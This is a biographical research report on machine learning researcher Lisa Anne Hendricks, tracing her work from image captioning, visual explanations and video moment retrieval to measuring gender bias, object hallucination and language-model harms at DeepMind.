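# Lisa Anne Hendricks: from describing images to evaluating the harms of AI models

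## Who is Lisa Anne Hendricks, and how has her career run?

Lisa Anne Hendricks is a machine learning researcher who works on AI systems that combine images with language and on measuring the harm AI models do. She completed a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2019 and joined DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, that autumn. At Berkeley she built programs that describe photographs, justify a classification in words and search video. At DeepMind she worked on tests for toxic and biased text, the experimental chatbot Sparrow and several long reports about the risks of AI.

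The two halves of her career are connected. By 2018 she and her co-authors were studying image-captioning programs that mentioned objects missing from the picture, or that guessed a person's gender from patterns in the training data. Chatbots later showed similar faults on a much larger scale, and by then she was at a laboratory that built large language models. Nearly all of this is joint work, so it is hard to separate her contribution from her co-authors'.

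Four terms recur in this report. Image captioning means producing a sentence that describes an image. A language model is a neural network (a program that learns by adjusting a very large set of numbers to fit examples) trained to predict text. It can write by repeatedly predicting the next word. A multimodal model handles more than one kind of data, which in Hendricks's work nearly always means images and text. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. For instance, a captioning benchmark might contain a few thousand photographs with human captions and a formula for measuring how closely a program's captions match them.

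### From cameras to computer vision

Hendricks first trained in hardware and physics. Her CV lists a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering from Rice University in Houston, completed in May 2013, with a concentration in signal processing. From 2011 to 2012 she studied graphene and carbon nanotubes under Junichiro Kono and developed a terahertz spectroscopy system to examine materials in high magnetic fields. In her last year she moved to Richard Baraniuk's research on compressive sensing, a way of reconstructing a signal from far fewer measurements than usual, and simulated a lensless camera.

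She spent two summers at Google as a hardware intern, also working on cameras. In 2012 she collected data on webcam image quality and ran a preference survey, and Google used the data to set colour specifications for Chromebook cameras. In 2013 she tested camera hardware for the Google Glass team. In all, she worked on cameras for about a year before she began studying how machines interpret images.

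Hendricks moved into computer vision partly by chance. In the acknowledgements of her thesis, *Visual Understanding through Natural Language*, Hendricks (2019) recalls that she did not apply to Berkeley as a computer vision student. Judy Hoffman and Georgia Gkioxari, from the vision groups there, introduced her to Trevor Darrell during the visit days for new students. She and Darrell talked about how reflections make a glass harder for a computer to recognise, and he became her adviser. She began in autumn 2013 and finished in spring 2019. Jitendra Malik and David Bamman were the other members of her thesis committee.

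Some of her early papers were not about language. *Lisa Anne Hendricks*, her entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, lists a 2015 workshop paper with Chelsea Finn and Darrell on making vision networks more compact, and two 2016 robotics papers with Katherine Kuchenbecker and others on judging surfaces from sight and touch together. All three came after the paper that set her direction.

### LRCN, an early captioning model

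In November 2014 Jeff Donahue, Hendricks and five colleagues released a model called the Long-term Recurrent Convolutional Network, or LRCN. It appeared the next year at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. Hendricks describes it in her thesis as one of the first captioning systems in which deep networks handle every step from image to sentence.

Earlier systems mostly worked as a pipeline. One component recognised the things in a picture ("chair") using hand-designed visual features, and another fitted the names into a sentence or fetched a stored sentence with similar content. Hendricks credits three developments with ending that approach. Deep networks classified images much better than systems built on hand-designed features, and what they learned for one task carried over to others. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, brought large gains in machine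 translation. Researchers also released collections of images with human-written descriptions that were large enough to train on.

LRCN puts these pieces together in a loop:

1. A convolutional network, the standard type of network for images at the time, takes in the picture. The system reads off an intermediate result, a list of numbers that encodes what the picture contains.
2. A marker meaning "start of sentence" goes into a recurrent network of a type known as an LSTM, which keeps a running memory of the words so far.
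3. The system joins the output of this first LSTM to the list of numbers for the image and passes both to a second LSTM.
4. From the second LSTM's output the system computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary and picks one, say "people".
5. That word becomes the next input, and the loop runs again ("playing", then "soccer") until the system picks a marker meaning "end of sentence".

Each step is therefore a classification problem. The input is the image *I* together with the words so far, and the possible answers are all the words in the vocabulary. For a human caption with words *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, training adjusts the network to make this quantity small:

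−[ log p(*w*₁ | *I*) + log p(*w*₂ | *I*, *w*₁) + … + log p(*w*ₙ | *I*, *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁) ]

The sum is large when the model gives a low probability to the word the human wrote. During training, the model usually gets the human's words as input at each step, even where its own guess was different. With a new picture, it has only its own guesses as input for the earlier words, so a wrong word early in the sentence affects everything after it.

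Other groups published similar models at about the same time, and the differences were small. Two of these models gave the network the image once, at the start of the sentence, whereas LRCN gave it the image at every word. A third combined words and image in a unit that had no memory of its own.

The first captioning networks scored well on the benchmarks, but other researchers soon found that a much cruder method, which found similar training pictures and copied one of their captions, did about as well. A model could evidently score well without composing a new sentence. Hendricks writes that it was unclear whether models like LRCN had learned to connect "cat" and "chair" to parts of a picture, or only to match whole images to whole sentences. Much of her doctoral research, on unfamiliar objects, invented objects and gender bias, follows from that doubt.

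### Berkeley, Adobe and Facebook

Marcus Rohrbach was the first postdoctoral researcher Hendricks worked with closely at Berkeley, and she thanks him for helping her turn "a hard, undefined question" into her first paper. Zeynep Akata, a visiting researcher, shaped her thinking on explainable AI, the attempt to make a system's decisions understandable to people. Kate Saenko co-authored papers with her from LRCN onwards, and Anna Rohrbach joined later for the papers on bias and on invented objects.

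Hendricks's video research came from her internships at Adobe in the summers of 2016 and 2017, where she worked under Bryan Russell on finding a passage of video from a written description. She writes that she would have pursued something different had she stayed at Berkeley. The project became a chapter of her thesis. In summer 2018 she interned at Facebook AI Research, where Devi Parikh and Dhruv Batra supervised her work on "embodied question answering", in which a simulated agent moves around a building to find the answer to a question. dblp lists no paper of hers with either of them up to August 2024.

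Several fellowships funded her doctorate. Her CV lists two from 2013, a Berkeley Chancellor's Fellowship and an NDSEG fellowship (funded by the US Department of Defense), and an Adobe Fellowship from 2017. The short biography in her poster abstract *Building Systems that Talk About What They See* (Hendricks, 2017) also lists one from Huawei. She was co-president of Berkeley's group for women in computer science and engineering in 2015–16 and co-organised the second Women in Computer Vision workshop in 2016.

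She has also done a good deal of reviewing papers for conferences, which is unpaid. CVPR named her an outstanding reviewer in 2018 and 2019, and EMNLP, a conference on language processing, gave her a best reviewer award in 2018. She has since served as an area chair at three language conferences and one vision conference, overseeing reviewers and recommending which papers to accept.

### DeepMind and after

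Hendricks joined DeepMind's Language Team in autumn 2019. On her CV she describes the job as research "at the intersection of language and vision", and her first papers from there fit that description. Two of them, in 2021, examined what multimodal models learn from pictures paired with text. She wrote both with Aida Nematzadeh, and John Mellor co-wrote one.

Her research widened in September 2021, when she co-wrote a study of attempts to make language models less toxic. In December she co-wrote a survey of the risks of language models. From then on she worked on both multimodal models and harm, with mostly different co-authors for each. Her main collaborators are below, with the years of their joint papers from dblp and, for 2025, from ML Anthology's *Hendricks, Lisa Anne* and the listing for Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), *CulturalFrames*.

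| Collaborator | Joint papers | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Trevor Darrell | 2014–2020 | captioning, explanations, bias, video |
| Marcus Rohrbach | 2014–2018 | captioning, explanations |
| Kate Saenko | 2014–2018 | captioning, gender bias, invented objects |
| Zeynep Akata | 2016–2018 | explanations of image classifiers |
| Anna Rohrbach | 2017–2018 | gender bias, invented objects, explanations |
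| Bryan Russell | 2017–2018 | finding moments in video |
| Aida Nematzadeh | 2021–2023 | what multimodal models learn |
| John Mellor | 2021–2022 | multimodal models, toxicity, Sparrow |
| Amelia Glaese | 2021–2022 | toxicity, Sparrow |
| Laura Weidinger | 2021–2025 | surveys of risk, safety evaluation |
| Maribeth Rauh | 2021–2025 | benchmarks for harm, representation |
| Iason Gabriel | 2021–2025 | risks, ethics of AI assistants |
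| William Isaac | 2021–2025 | risks, safety evaluation |
| Verena Rieser | 2023–2025 | safety evaluation, AI assistants, culture |
| Aishwarya Agrawal | 2023–2025 | multimodal models, cultural knowledge |

Her current position is uncertain. Her CV lists her on the Language Team from 2019 to the "present", but it is undated and its newest publications are from 2021. In May 2023 she was still using a DeepMind email address. In April 2024, *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) listed her under Google DeepMind, the laboratory's name since a merger in 2023, but gave no team or job title.

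Her papers continue past that date. *Century*, on how AI models handle sensitive historical images, appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025. *CulturalFrames*, on whether image generators meet people's cultural expectations, came out as a preprint in June 2025 and then in the EMNLP proceedings. Neither is strong evidence of where she works in December 2026, because papers often appear long after the work is done and people change employers in between, so naming her current team or title would be a guess.

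### How to read her name on a paper

Lisa Anne Hendricks's profile on the bibliographic site CSAuthors lists at least 44 papers from 2015 to 2025. This count is somewhat high because it includes three versions of one paper on gender bias and two versions of the DeepMind study behind Chinchilla, a 2022 language model. The order of authors on the papers is more informative than the total.

In machine learning, the first author has usually done the most work and the last author has often supervised it, though teams depart from these conventions. An asterisk marks equal contributors. Hendricks's CV has ten selected papers from her doctoral years; she is first author on six and second on the other four. Two of the ten carry asterisks, and it would be wrong to credit either to Hendricks alone. She shares first place on the gender bias paper with Kaylee Burns, whose name comes first on the March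 2018 preprint and second in the conference version. She shares first place on the paper about invented objects with Anna Rohrbach.

After 2021 her name moves towards the end of author lists. She is the last of twelve authors on both *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022), a guide to designing benchmarks for harm, and *Century*. On the Sparrow paper of 2022, she is next to last of 34, after DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and just before Geoffrey Irving. These positions suggest a senior or supervising role, though author lists alone can't prove one.

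Hendricks's contribution to the large reports is harder to judge from the author lists. She is seventeenth of 80 authors on the paper about Gopher, DeepMind's large language model of 2021, and eighth of 22 on the Chinchilla study. She is fourth of 57 on *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a prominent position that says little about which of its arguments are hers. The April 2024 report by Weidinger and colleagues, unusually, labels its lead and senior authors, and she is in neither group.

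### What she has said in her own name

Because so much of her work is joint, statements of her own would be valuable, but there are few. Google DeepMind's *Speaking of intelligence* (2022), a podcast episode on the promise and ethical problems of language models, lists her, with her surname misspelled, as an interviewee alongside Irving, Weidinger, Chris Dyer and Angeliki Lazaridou. The show notes do not quote any of the five.

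Hendricks comes closest to giving a personal view in *Towards Rigorous Benchmarking and Mitigation of Harm in Language Models* (Hendricks, 2023), her slides for a reading group at University College London in May 2023. Most of the talk covers team projects on anticipating harms, then measuring and reducing them. Near the end she offers a "hot take": "Rigorous measurement is the hardest thing to do!" She says this is because models quickly reach the top scores on fixed benchmarks, and because measuring harm requires new techniques and more attention to users. She suggests borrowing methods from the social sciences and from research on how people use computers.

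That is an opinion about research methods. There is no known interview or essay in which she takes a position on AI regulation or on whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. She has co-authored reports that discuss risk at length, but those present the view of a team.

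## What did her research on vision and language contribute?

The systems that Hendricks built at Berkeley and the models she first studied at DeepMind are now outdated. A single general-purpose multimodal model from 2025 or 2026 can caption an unfamiliar animal, give a reason for the name it chose and answer questions about a video, all from written requests. It learns from far more images and text than the Berkeley group had. Some of the tests have lasted longer than the systems, and researchers were still using one of hers in November 2025.

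### Describing an object that has no example captions

Early captioning models such as LRCN could only name objects that appeared in their captioned training photographs. MSCOCO, the standard collection of captioned photographs, has 80 annotated types of object, while ImageNet, a collection of labelled images without captions, covers thousands. A network could therefore learn to recognise an otter but not to use the word "otter" in a sentence. *Deep Compositional Captioning* (Hendricks, Venugopalan and Rohrbach, 2015) proposed a model called the Deep Compositional Captioner (DCC) to solve this.

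DCC has two parts that train separately. An image classifier gives the probability that a picture contains each of several hundred concepts, and it learns "otter" from labelled ImageNet photographs. A language model learns from ordinary text how people use the word. A final layer combines the two to choose the next word of the caption:

p(next word) = softmax(*f*ᵢ*W*ᵢ + *f*ₗ*W*ₗ + *b*)

Here *f*ᵢ is the classifier's list of probabilities and *f*ₗ is the language model's encoding of the sentence so far. *W*ᵢ and *W*ₗ are tables of learned weights, *b* is an adjustment for each word, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *W*ᵢ is trained only on captioned photographs, so it has no useful weights for "otter".

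DCC gets them by copying from a similar word. It uses word2vec, a program that represents words as lists of numbers so that words with similar uses have similar lists. The closest suitable word to "otter" was "bird", and for "alpaca" it was "sheep". The thesis works through the alpaca case:

1. DCC copies the weights for choosing the word "sheep" to the word "alpaca", so that "alpaca" fits into the same kinds of sentence.
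2. It makes the link from the alpaca detector to the word "alpaca" as strong as the link from the sheep detector to "sheep".
3. It sets the links from the sheep detector to "alpaca" and from the alpaca detector to "sheep" to zero, so that neither animal prompts the other's name.

The transfer changed DCC's description of one photograph of an otter from a couple of birds on a green field to an otter on a green field.

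For the test, the team removed every training example that mentioned any of eight MSCOCO objects, including zebras, pizzas and bottles. Standard caption scores were little use because a caption of a tennis match can score well without the word "racket", so the team used the F1 score, 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*). *TP* counts captions that correctly mention the object, *FP* those that wrongly mention it and *FN* those that wrongly leave it out.

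| System | Average F1 on the eight objects (%) |
|---|---|
| LRCN | 0 |
| DCC before transfer | 0 |
| DCC after transfer | 39.8 |
| Novel Object Captioner (2017) | 48.8 |
| Model trained with captions for all eight | 54.8 |

DCC's scores varied widely by object, with 79.9% on zebras and 4.6% on bottles, which are often small in the picture. Copying weights between words also caused odd grammar. DCC copied the weights for "racket" from "tennis", so it wrote of a man "playing a racket".

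The Novel Object Captioner (NOC), from a paper by Subhashini Venugopalan as first author with Hendricks as a co-author, trains the classifier, the language model and the captioner together with shared weights instead of copying. It minimises the sum of their three losses (a loss measures how wrong a model's outputs are). Training them together matters because a network trained only on captions tends to overwrite what it had learned about other objects. When the team left out the classifier and language model losses, F1 fell from 48.8% to 25.4%.

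NOC's advantage over DCC was much smaller when its extra images and text came from outside MSCOCO (36.5% against 34.9%). It named 582 of 638 new ImageNet objects, compared with 363 for DCC, but an object counted if NOC named it in at least one picture. On average, it named the object in only about a quarter of the pictures. Hendricks points out that both methods need their own network design, so they couldn't benefit directly when other groups built better captioners. Later methods avoided that problem.

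### Explaining a decision in words

Someone using a bird classifier may want to know why it chose a particular species. Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, argued that a good answer has to be true of the particular image and specific to the class. This separates an explanation from a description and from a definition, as the thesis shows with a photograph of a western grebe:

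| Kind of sentence | True of this image? | Specific to the species? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | yes | not necessarily | large bird, white neck, black back, in the water |
| Definition | not necessarily | yes | yellow pointy beak, white neck and belly, black back |
| Explanation | yes | yes | long white neck, pointy yellow beak, red eye |

The description would also fit a Laysan albatross, but the red eye rules the albatross out.

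The system extends LRCN. Its sentence generator receives the classifier's chosen species as well as the image, and training adds a second goal to the usual one of predicting a human's words. The generator writes a sentence *w*, and a separate network tries to identify the species *C* from that sentence alone. The probability it gives to the correct species is the reward, *R*(*w*) = p(*C* | *w*). Training then minimises

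*L*(words) − λ · E[*R*(*w*)]

where *L*(words) is the ordinary captioning loss, E means the average over sentences the generator might write, and λ sets how much the reward counts. The second term is the discriminative loss. It applies to whole sentences because many birds are black and many have red eyes, while an all-black bird with a bright red eye is probably a bronzed cowbird. Choosing a word is a jump from one option to another, so ordinary training can't trace the reward back through it. The team used REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that makes a sentence more likely in proportion to its reward.

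The tests used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The species-guessing network identified the species correctly from 54% of the new system's sentences, compared with 15% of plain descriptions. That comparison favours the new system, which was trained to write sentences that the same network would classify correctly. With a different classifier, the gain was much smaller, from 63.6% to 65.6%. People matching a sentence to one of two similar birds were right 56% of the time with explanations and 52% with descriptions, where guessing would give 50%. Two experienced bird watchers ranked the explanations best on average, by a narrow margin.

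Another problem was that if most grebes have red eyes, the generator can learn to mention red eyes without using the picture. In *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018), Hendricks, Ronghang Hu, Darrell and Akata added a check called the phrase critic. The system generates 100 candidate sentences and extracts phrases such as "black tail". A visual grounding model draws a box around the best match for each phrase and scores the match. The critic combines these results into one score for the sentence, and the system keeps the best candidate that is also fluent. The team trained the critic to score true sentences higher than altered versions, such as one with "red head" changed to "black head".

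With the critic, 62% of sentences contained no false phrase, compared with 52% when the system chose the most fluent candidate. In one of the remaining errors, the system described a bird as having a red beak because the bird was holding a red fruit.

A final experiment tested whether the explanations helped people judge the classifier's answers. People saw a bird photograph and decided whether to accept the classifier's answer, which was wrong half the time. They did not see the species name, so bird experts had no advantage. They did little better than chance with the photograph alone, but were right about 62% of the time when they also saw an explanation and its boxes. One likely reason is that the generator works from the classifier's label, so when the label is wrong, the text may mention features that the bird plainly lacks.

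That is useful, but it doesn't show how the classifier reached its answer. The generator is a separate network, and nothing in its training checks which features the classifier relied on. If the classifier recognised grebes by the water around them, the generator could still write a sentence about red eyes. Hendricks accepts this in her thesis, where she calls the sentences "rationalizations" and distinguishes them from "introspective explanations" of a network's internal activity. She defends them on the grounds that people can use a justification without knowing how the system works.

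In a 2020 interview with CVPR Daily, Darrell said that his work with Hendricks had led them to stop treating user trust as the goal of explanations. He said explanations could also make the system more accurate, much as showing their work can help students. The thesis had left that question open, and its results were discouraging. A classifier that worked from the explanatory phrases was 65.6% accurate, compared with 83.9% for the ordinary one. An explanation could serve either purpose without faithfully describing how the system made its decision, but someone auditing a classifier would need a faithful description. The same objection applies to the reasons that current multimodal models write on request.

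Hendricks also co-wrote *Multimodal Explanations* (2018), led by Dong Huk Park, which pairs a written reason with a map of the image regions that received most weight. She notes in her thesis that this method doesn't ensure that the features in the text are present in the image. The map is also limited, since it would highlight the beak whether the text read "long beak" or "short beak".

### Finding a moment in a video

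In *Localizing Moments in Video with Natural Language* (2017), Hendricks, Russell, Darrell and three others worked on moment localization, which means finding the start and end of the video segment that a sentence describes. Another group began working on the problem at about the same time. For example, in a video of a girl jumping, falling over and jumping again, someone might want the part where "the little girl jumps back up after falling". A search for "girl" or "jumping" would return too much of the video.

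They needed new data, so they built DiDeMo (Distinct Describable Moments), a dataset of over 10,000 unedited personal videos from Flickr with about 40,000 descriptions. Annotators saw each 25- to 30-second video as a row of five-second segments. One person chose a moment and described it, then three others tried to find it from the description. The team kept the description if at least three of the four people roughly agreed on the moment.

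A moment is any unbroken run of segments. A 30-second video has six segments, so there are six runs of one segment, five of two, and so on down to one run of six, for a total of 21 possible answers. About 95% of descriptions referred to one or two segments, and people described early moments more often than late ones.

The team's model, the Moment Context Network, converts the sentence and each candidate moment into lists of numbers and picks the moment whose list is closest to the sentence's. Its input for each moment includes the content of the moment's segments, an average over the whole video, and the start and end times. Training moves a sentence's numbers closer to those of the moment it describes and further from those of other moments in the same video and moments in the same time slot in other videos.

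| Method, on the DiDeMo test set | First choice correct (%) | Correct answer in top five (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible score, given annotators' disagreements | 74.8 | 100 |
| Moment Context Network | 28.1 | 78.2 |
| Choosing the moments annotators pick most often | 19.4 | 66.4 |
| CCA, a statistical method for matching text and images | 18.1 | 52.1 |
| Model for finding objects in photographs | 16.2 | 43.9 |

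The method in the third row ignores both the sentence and the video, yet it beats two trained models. The network's advantage also came largely from timing. On the validation set (data kept aside for comparing designs), it scored 18.7% from the segments alone and 19.9% with the whole-video average. Adding the start and end times raised this to 27.6%. Hendricks calls this "conceptually" less satisfying, since the model may depend more on when things happen than on what happens. She adds that another group had since beaten the network without using the times.

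The network also had no way to relate two events, which is necessary to understand "before" and "after". DiDeMo had too few examples to teach this, with 198 uses of "before" and 119 of "after". The follow-up paper, *Localizing Moments in Video with Temporal Language* (2018), introduced a dataset called TEMPO. One part consists of existing DiDeMo sentences joined using templates such as "X before Y". The other has over 20,000 sentences that people wrote using "before", "after", "then" or "while".

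The new model pairs each candidate moment with every possible context moment and keeps the best-scoring pair. For "the girl talks before she bends down", the pair should be a moment of talking and a later moment of bending. On the human-written part of TEMPO, with DiDeMo sentences included in the average, the model's first choice was correct 20.8% of the time, compared with 19.4% for the older network. When the model was given the correct context moment, this rose to 32.6%, so finding that moment was a large part of the difficulty. On "before" sentences, choosing common moments scored 29.3%, better than the older network (26.8%) and close to the new model (32.3%).

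Other researchers found similar shortcuts in two other datasets, Charades-STA and ActivityNet Captions. *Uncovering Hidden Challenges in Query-Based Video Moment Retrieval* (2020) reports that in Charades-STA, moments described with the verb "open" tend to come at the start of a video and those with "leave" at the end. *Learning Sample Importance for Cross-Scenario Video Temporal Grounding* (2022) reports that models could still use such patterns to locate moments with every word of the query hidden. *Can Shuffling Video Benefit Temporal Bias Problem* (2022) explains that test sets had the same patterns as training sets, so a model that learned them could score well.

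*A Closer Look at Temporal Sentence Grounding in Videos* (2021) makes a separate criticism of DiDeMo, describing its five-second units as an obvious disadvantage. The units are coarse, but exact times would have been less reliable than they look. When people marked start and end points freely in a small trial, their marks had a standard deviation of about 2.5 seconds.

The bias problem has persisted. *Diversified Augmentation with Domain Adaptation for Debiased Video Temporal Grounding* (2025) gives the example of "play", which in one dataset usually refers to the first half of the video. The paper's correction raised one model's score from 46.7% to 54.9% on a test set with different timing. *Training-free Video Temporal Grounding using Large-scale Pre-trained Models* (2024) instead uses large general models without training them on these datasets.

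### What makes multimodal transformers work

By the time Hendricks joined DeepMind, the field was moving to transformers, networks in which each part of the input draws on other parts through a weighting process called attention. Multimodal transformers, trained on millions of images with text, did well on many benchmarks, but it was unclear why. In *Decoupling the Role of Data, Attention, and Losses in Multimodal Transformers*, Hendricks, Mellor and colleagues (2021) varied these three factors one at a time. In their main test, a model had to match a caption to the right photograph among 1,000 from a dataset it had not trained on.

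Attention between words and image regions mattered most to performance. The full model ranked the correct photograph first 41.9% of the time, compared with 16.9% for a model of the same size with attention only within the text and within the image. A model with a single layer of two-way attention reached 37.2%, better than the 33.6% of a deeper model with attention in only one direction.

More data did not always help. Training on SBU, which has a million Flickr images with their users' captions, gave worse results than training on MSCOCO, which has 83,000 images with captions written for the dataset. The team suggested that this was probably because of SBU captions that don't match their pictures. Training the models to predict hidden words was essential, since accuracy halved without it, but training them to predict hidden image regions was unnecessary.

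These scores didn't show whether a model understood a whole sentence or mostly matched its nouns. Hendricks and Nematzadeh (2021) tested this in *Probing Image-Language Transformers for Verb Understanding* with a benchmark they built, SVO-Probes, which has over 48,000 image–sentence pairs and covers 421 verbs. It pairs a sentence such as "a girl lies on the grass" with a matching image and with one where only the subject, verb or object differs, for example a girl sitting on the grass. The model has to classify each pair as matching or not. All the words come from Conceptual Captions, the web dataset that most of the models had trained on, so unfamiliar vocabulary can't explain a failure.

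The full model from the earlier study accepted 93.8% of the true pairs but rejected only 34.8% of the false ones, for an average of 64.3%. It rejected 52.4% of pairs with the wrong object, 39.5% with the wrong subject and 27.8% with the wrong verb. Verbs were hardest for every model, whether the word combinations were rare or common in the training data, and "cut", "argue" and "break" were among the worst. A simple baseline without attention between text and image averaged 66.3%, slightly better than the full model, which had been the best at finding photographs.

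Training data was part of the cause. Conceptual Captions takes its text from the web, where captions often fit their images only loosely, so a model trained on it can learn to treat loosely related pairs as matches. The same model trained on MSCOCO, which is smaller and cleaner, rejected 60.9% of the false pairs but also accepted fewer of the true ones.

Later researchers have used SVO-Probes in other ways. *Beyond Image-Text Matching* (2024) describes a test that hides the verb in a true caption and checks whether the correct verb is among the model's top five guesses. Models succeeded about 60% of the time even with the whole image hidden, so they can often guess the verb from the other words. In *Discovering Meaningful Units with Visually Grounded Semantics from Image Captions* (2025), a new model beats a standard transformer on SVO-Probes, but the score depends only on how the model ranks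 the image–text pairs. Hendricks and Nematzadeh had decided against ranking because it is too lenient, since a model would pass even if it gave the right image 0.91 and the wrong one 0.90.

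## How did her work turn from biased captions to language model harms?

Hendricks is not known to have explained why she moved from captioning to the harms of language models, so any account of the change is inferred from her papers. They suggest that it was gradual. In 2018 she worked on two projects about captioning models that repeat patterns in their training data, and later, at DeepMind, she worked on similar faults in models that learn from text alone.

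Two chapters of Hendricks's thesis cover the 2018 projects, and she traces both problems to bias in the training data. For example, if otters appear in 70% of the training images, a model might mention them in 85% of its captions for new images.

### Counting objects that aren't in the picture

In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) studied captions that mention objects not in the image. In one example, a model described a woman on a phone as sitting on a bench, but there was no bench. The caption scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a standard measure of similarity to human captions. Another model's correct caption, which didn't mention a bench, scored only 0.54.

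The team proposed a measure called CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which has a version for objects and a version for sentences:

CHAIRᵢ = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

A program looks for the 80 MSCOCO object types in each caption, using a list of synonyms so that "player" counts as a person. An object counts as present in the image if MSCOCO's labels include it or if one of the human captions mentions it. Both sources are necessary because the labels cover dining tables but not coffee tables, and people often leave objects out of their captions.

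Here is an invented set of four captions:

| Objects in the picture | Caption | Objects mentioned | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| person, dog, frisbee | A man throws a frisbee to a dog | 3 | 0 |
| cat, bed | A cat on a bed next to a laptop | 3 | 1 (laptop) |
| person, dining table, pizza | A woman at a table with a pizza, a fork and a cup | 5 | 2 (fork, cup) |
| bus | A bus on a street | 1 | 0 |

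Three of the 12 objects are hallucinations, so CHAIRᵢ is 25%. Two of the four captions contain a hallucination, so CHAIRₛ is 50%. "Street" doesn't count because it isn't one of the 80 types.

On the standard test images, 7.4% to 17.7% of captions contained a hallucinated object, depending on the model. LRCN, the captioning model Hendricks helped build in 2014, had the highest rate. Models with better standard scores usually hallucinated less, with important exceptions. Training a model called TopDown to maximise CIDEr raised that score from 107.6 to 117.2, but also raised the share of captions with a hallucination from 8.4% to 13.6%. The team explained that CIDEr may not penalise hallucinations enough.

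To look for causes, the team compared the errors with the predictions of two other models, one that used only the picture and one that used only the preceding words. The models that hallucinated most tended to make errors that the words-only model would also make. Dining tables were the most common hallucination, often after words such as "sitting".

CHAIR also helped slightly in predicting which captions people preferred. Adding it to CIDEr raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.28 to 0.32.

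Researchers still use CHAIR, but on much longer texts. The 2018 captions averaged about nine words. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) applies it to 500 images with outputs of up to 512 tokens (words or parts of words), and *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) uses the same limit and asks models for detailed descriptions. Under the sentence version, longer texts are much more likely to count as containing a hallucination. If each object a model mentions has a 5% chance of being absent from the picture, independently of the others, a caption with three objects has a 14% chance of containing a hallucination, while a description with 20 objects has a 64% chance.

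*Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) points out that CHAIR also needs a list of object types in advance and can't detect a wrong colour or action. A model can improve its score by mentioning fewer objects, so *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) also reports recall, the share of the objects in the picture that the caption mentions.

### Guessing gender from the background

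In the other 2018 project, *Women also Snowboard*, Burns, Hendricks and colleagues examined how captioning models choose between "man" and "woman". The models' training photographs showed about three men for every woman, and some objects appeared mostly with one gender. A model could therefore write "man" because it detected a snowboard, without using the person's appearance. Showing the model equal numbers of men and women barely helped, possibly because some objects still appeared mostly with one gender.

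The team's model, Equalizer, adds two terms to the ordinary captioning loss. For the Appearance Confusion Loss, the team covers the person in the training photograph with a flat colour. The model should then have no basis for choosing a gender, so the loss is the gap between the two probabilities:

| p("woman") − p("man") |

The Confident Loss applies when the person is visible. If the human caption contains "woman", the loss is

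p("man") / (p("woman") + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. For "man", the two words swap places. Suppose the model gives "woman" a probability of 0.5, "man" 0.2 and "person" 0.3. The loss is about 0.4, and it would be about 2.5 if the probabilities of "woman" and "man" were the other way round. The term depends only on the ratio between the two gendered words, so the model can still choose "person" when the evidence is weak.

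Equalizer cut the share of captions with the wrong gender from 12.8% to 7.0%. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women, the error fell from 19.3% to 8.1%. The results for each gender, on the first test set, were quite different:

| People in the photographs | Model | Correct gender (%) | Wrong gender (%) | No gender given (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Ordinary | 46.3 | 34.1 | 19.6 |
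| Women | Equalizer | 57.4 | 13.0 | 29.6 |
| Men | Ordinary | 75.1 | 4.2 | 20.7 |
| Men | Equalizer | 59.0 | 4.6 | 36.4 |

Equalizer's captions improved a lot for women. For men, the main change was that it wrote a neutral word such as "person" where the ordinary model had correctly written "man". The team counted the closer match between the results for women and men as a gain in fairness, but someone who wanted the most informative captions might disagree.

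Equalizer also relied more on the person. The team found that the part of the image that most influenced the word "man" was on the person 45.2% of the time, up from 34.3%. But Equalizer did not remove the bias, and with the person covered, it still produced male words about twice as often as female ones. The gender labels came from people who captioned the photographs, not from the people in them, so the tests measure agreement about outward appearance.

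A caption that calls a snowboarder "a man" is often correct, and when it is wrong, the mistake is small. The bias shows only in the pattern across many captions. The DeepMind papers later called this kind of problem a distributional harm.

### Anticipating harm from language models

In her May 2023 talk, Hendricks sorted this later work into anticipating, measuring and mitigating harm, and used the chatbot Sparrow as her example of mitigation. The order helps explain the work but isn't chronological, since the first measurement study came out three months before the risk survey.

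That survey is Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues' *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021). It describes 21 risks in six areas:

| Risk area | Source of the risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | Prejudice in the training text | Defining a family as a married man and woman with children |
| Information hazards | Private or dangerous facts that the model learns or infers | Revealing someone's personal data |
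| Misinformation harms | False statements that the model rates as likely | Bad medical or legal advice |
| Malicious uses | People who want to cause harm | Personalised scams |
| Human–computer interaction harms | The conversational format | Trusting a chatbot too much because it seems human |
| Automation, access and environmental harms | Wide use with uneven benefits | Worse jobs, high energy use |

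The team worked on the report from autumn 2020 to summer 2021. They collected risks from research on AI ethics, AI safety, linguistics, race and gender, and from news reports and civil society groups, then added some from their own experience. They left out the benefits of language models, the working conditions of people who label data, models that also handle images, and dangers that depend on abilities several years away. Hendricks is nineteenth of 23 authors, and the report does not identify her part.

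*Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), the conference version by Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, kept the six areas and 21 risks but renamed two areas. In the first, "toxicity" became "hate speech", and the last became "environmental and socioeconomic harms". Both versions distinguish risks that researchers had already observed from those they only anticipated, but the 2022 version builds this distinction into its structure. It gives evidence and possible remedies for observed risks and covers anticipated ones in shorter sections. It still classed scams, help with cyberattacks and overreliance on chatbots as anticipated risks.

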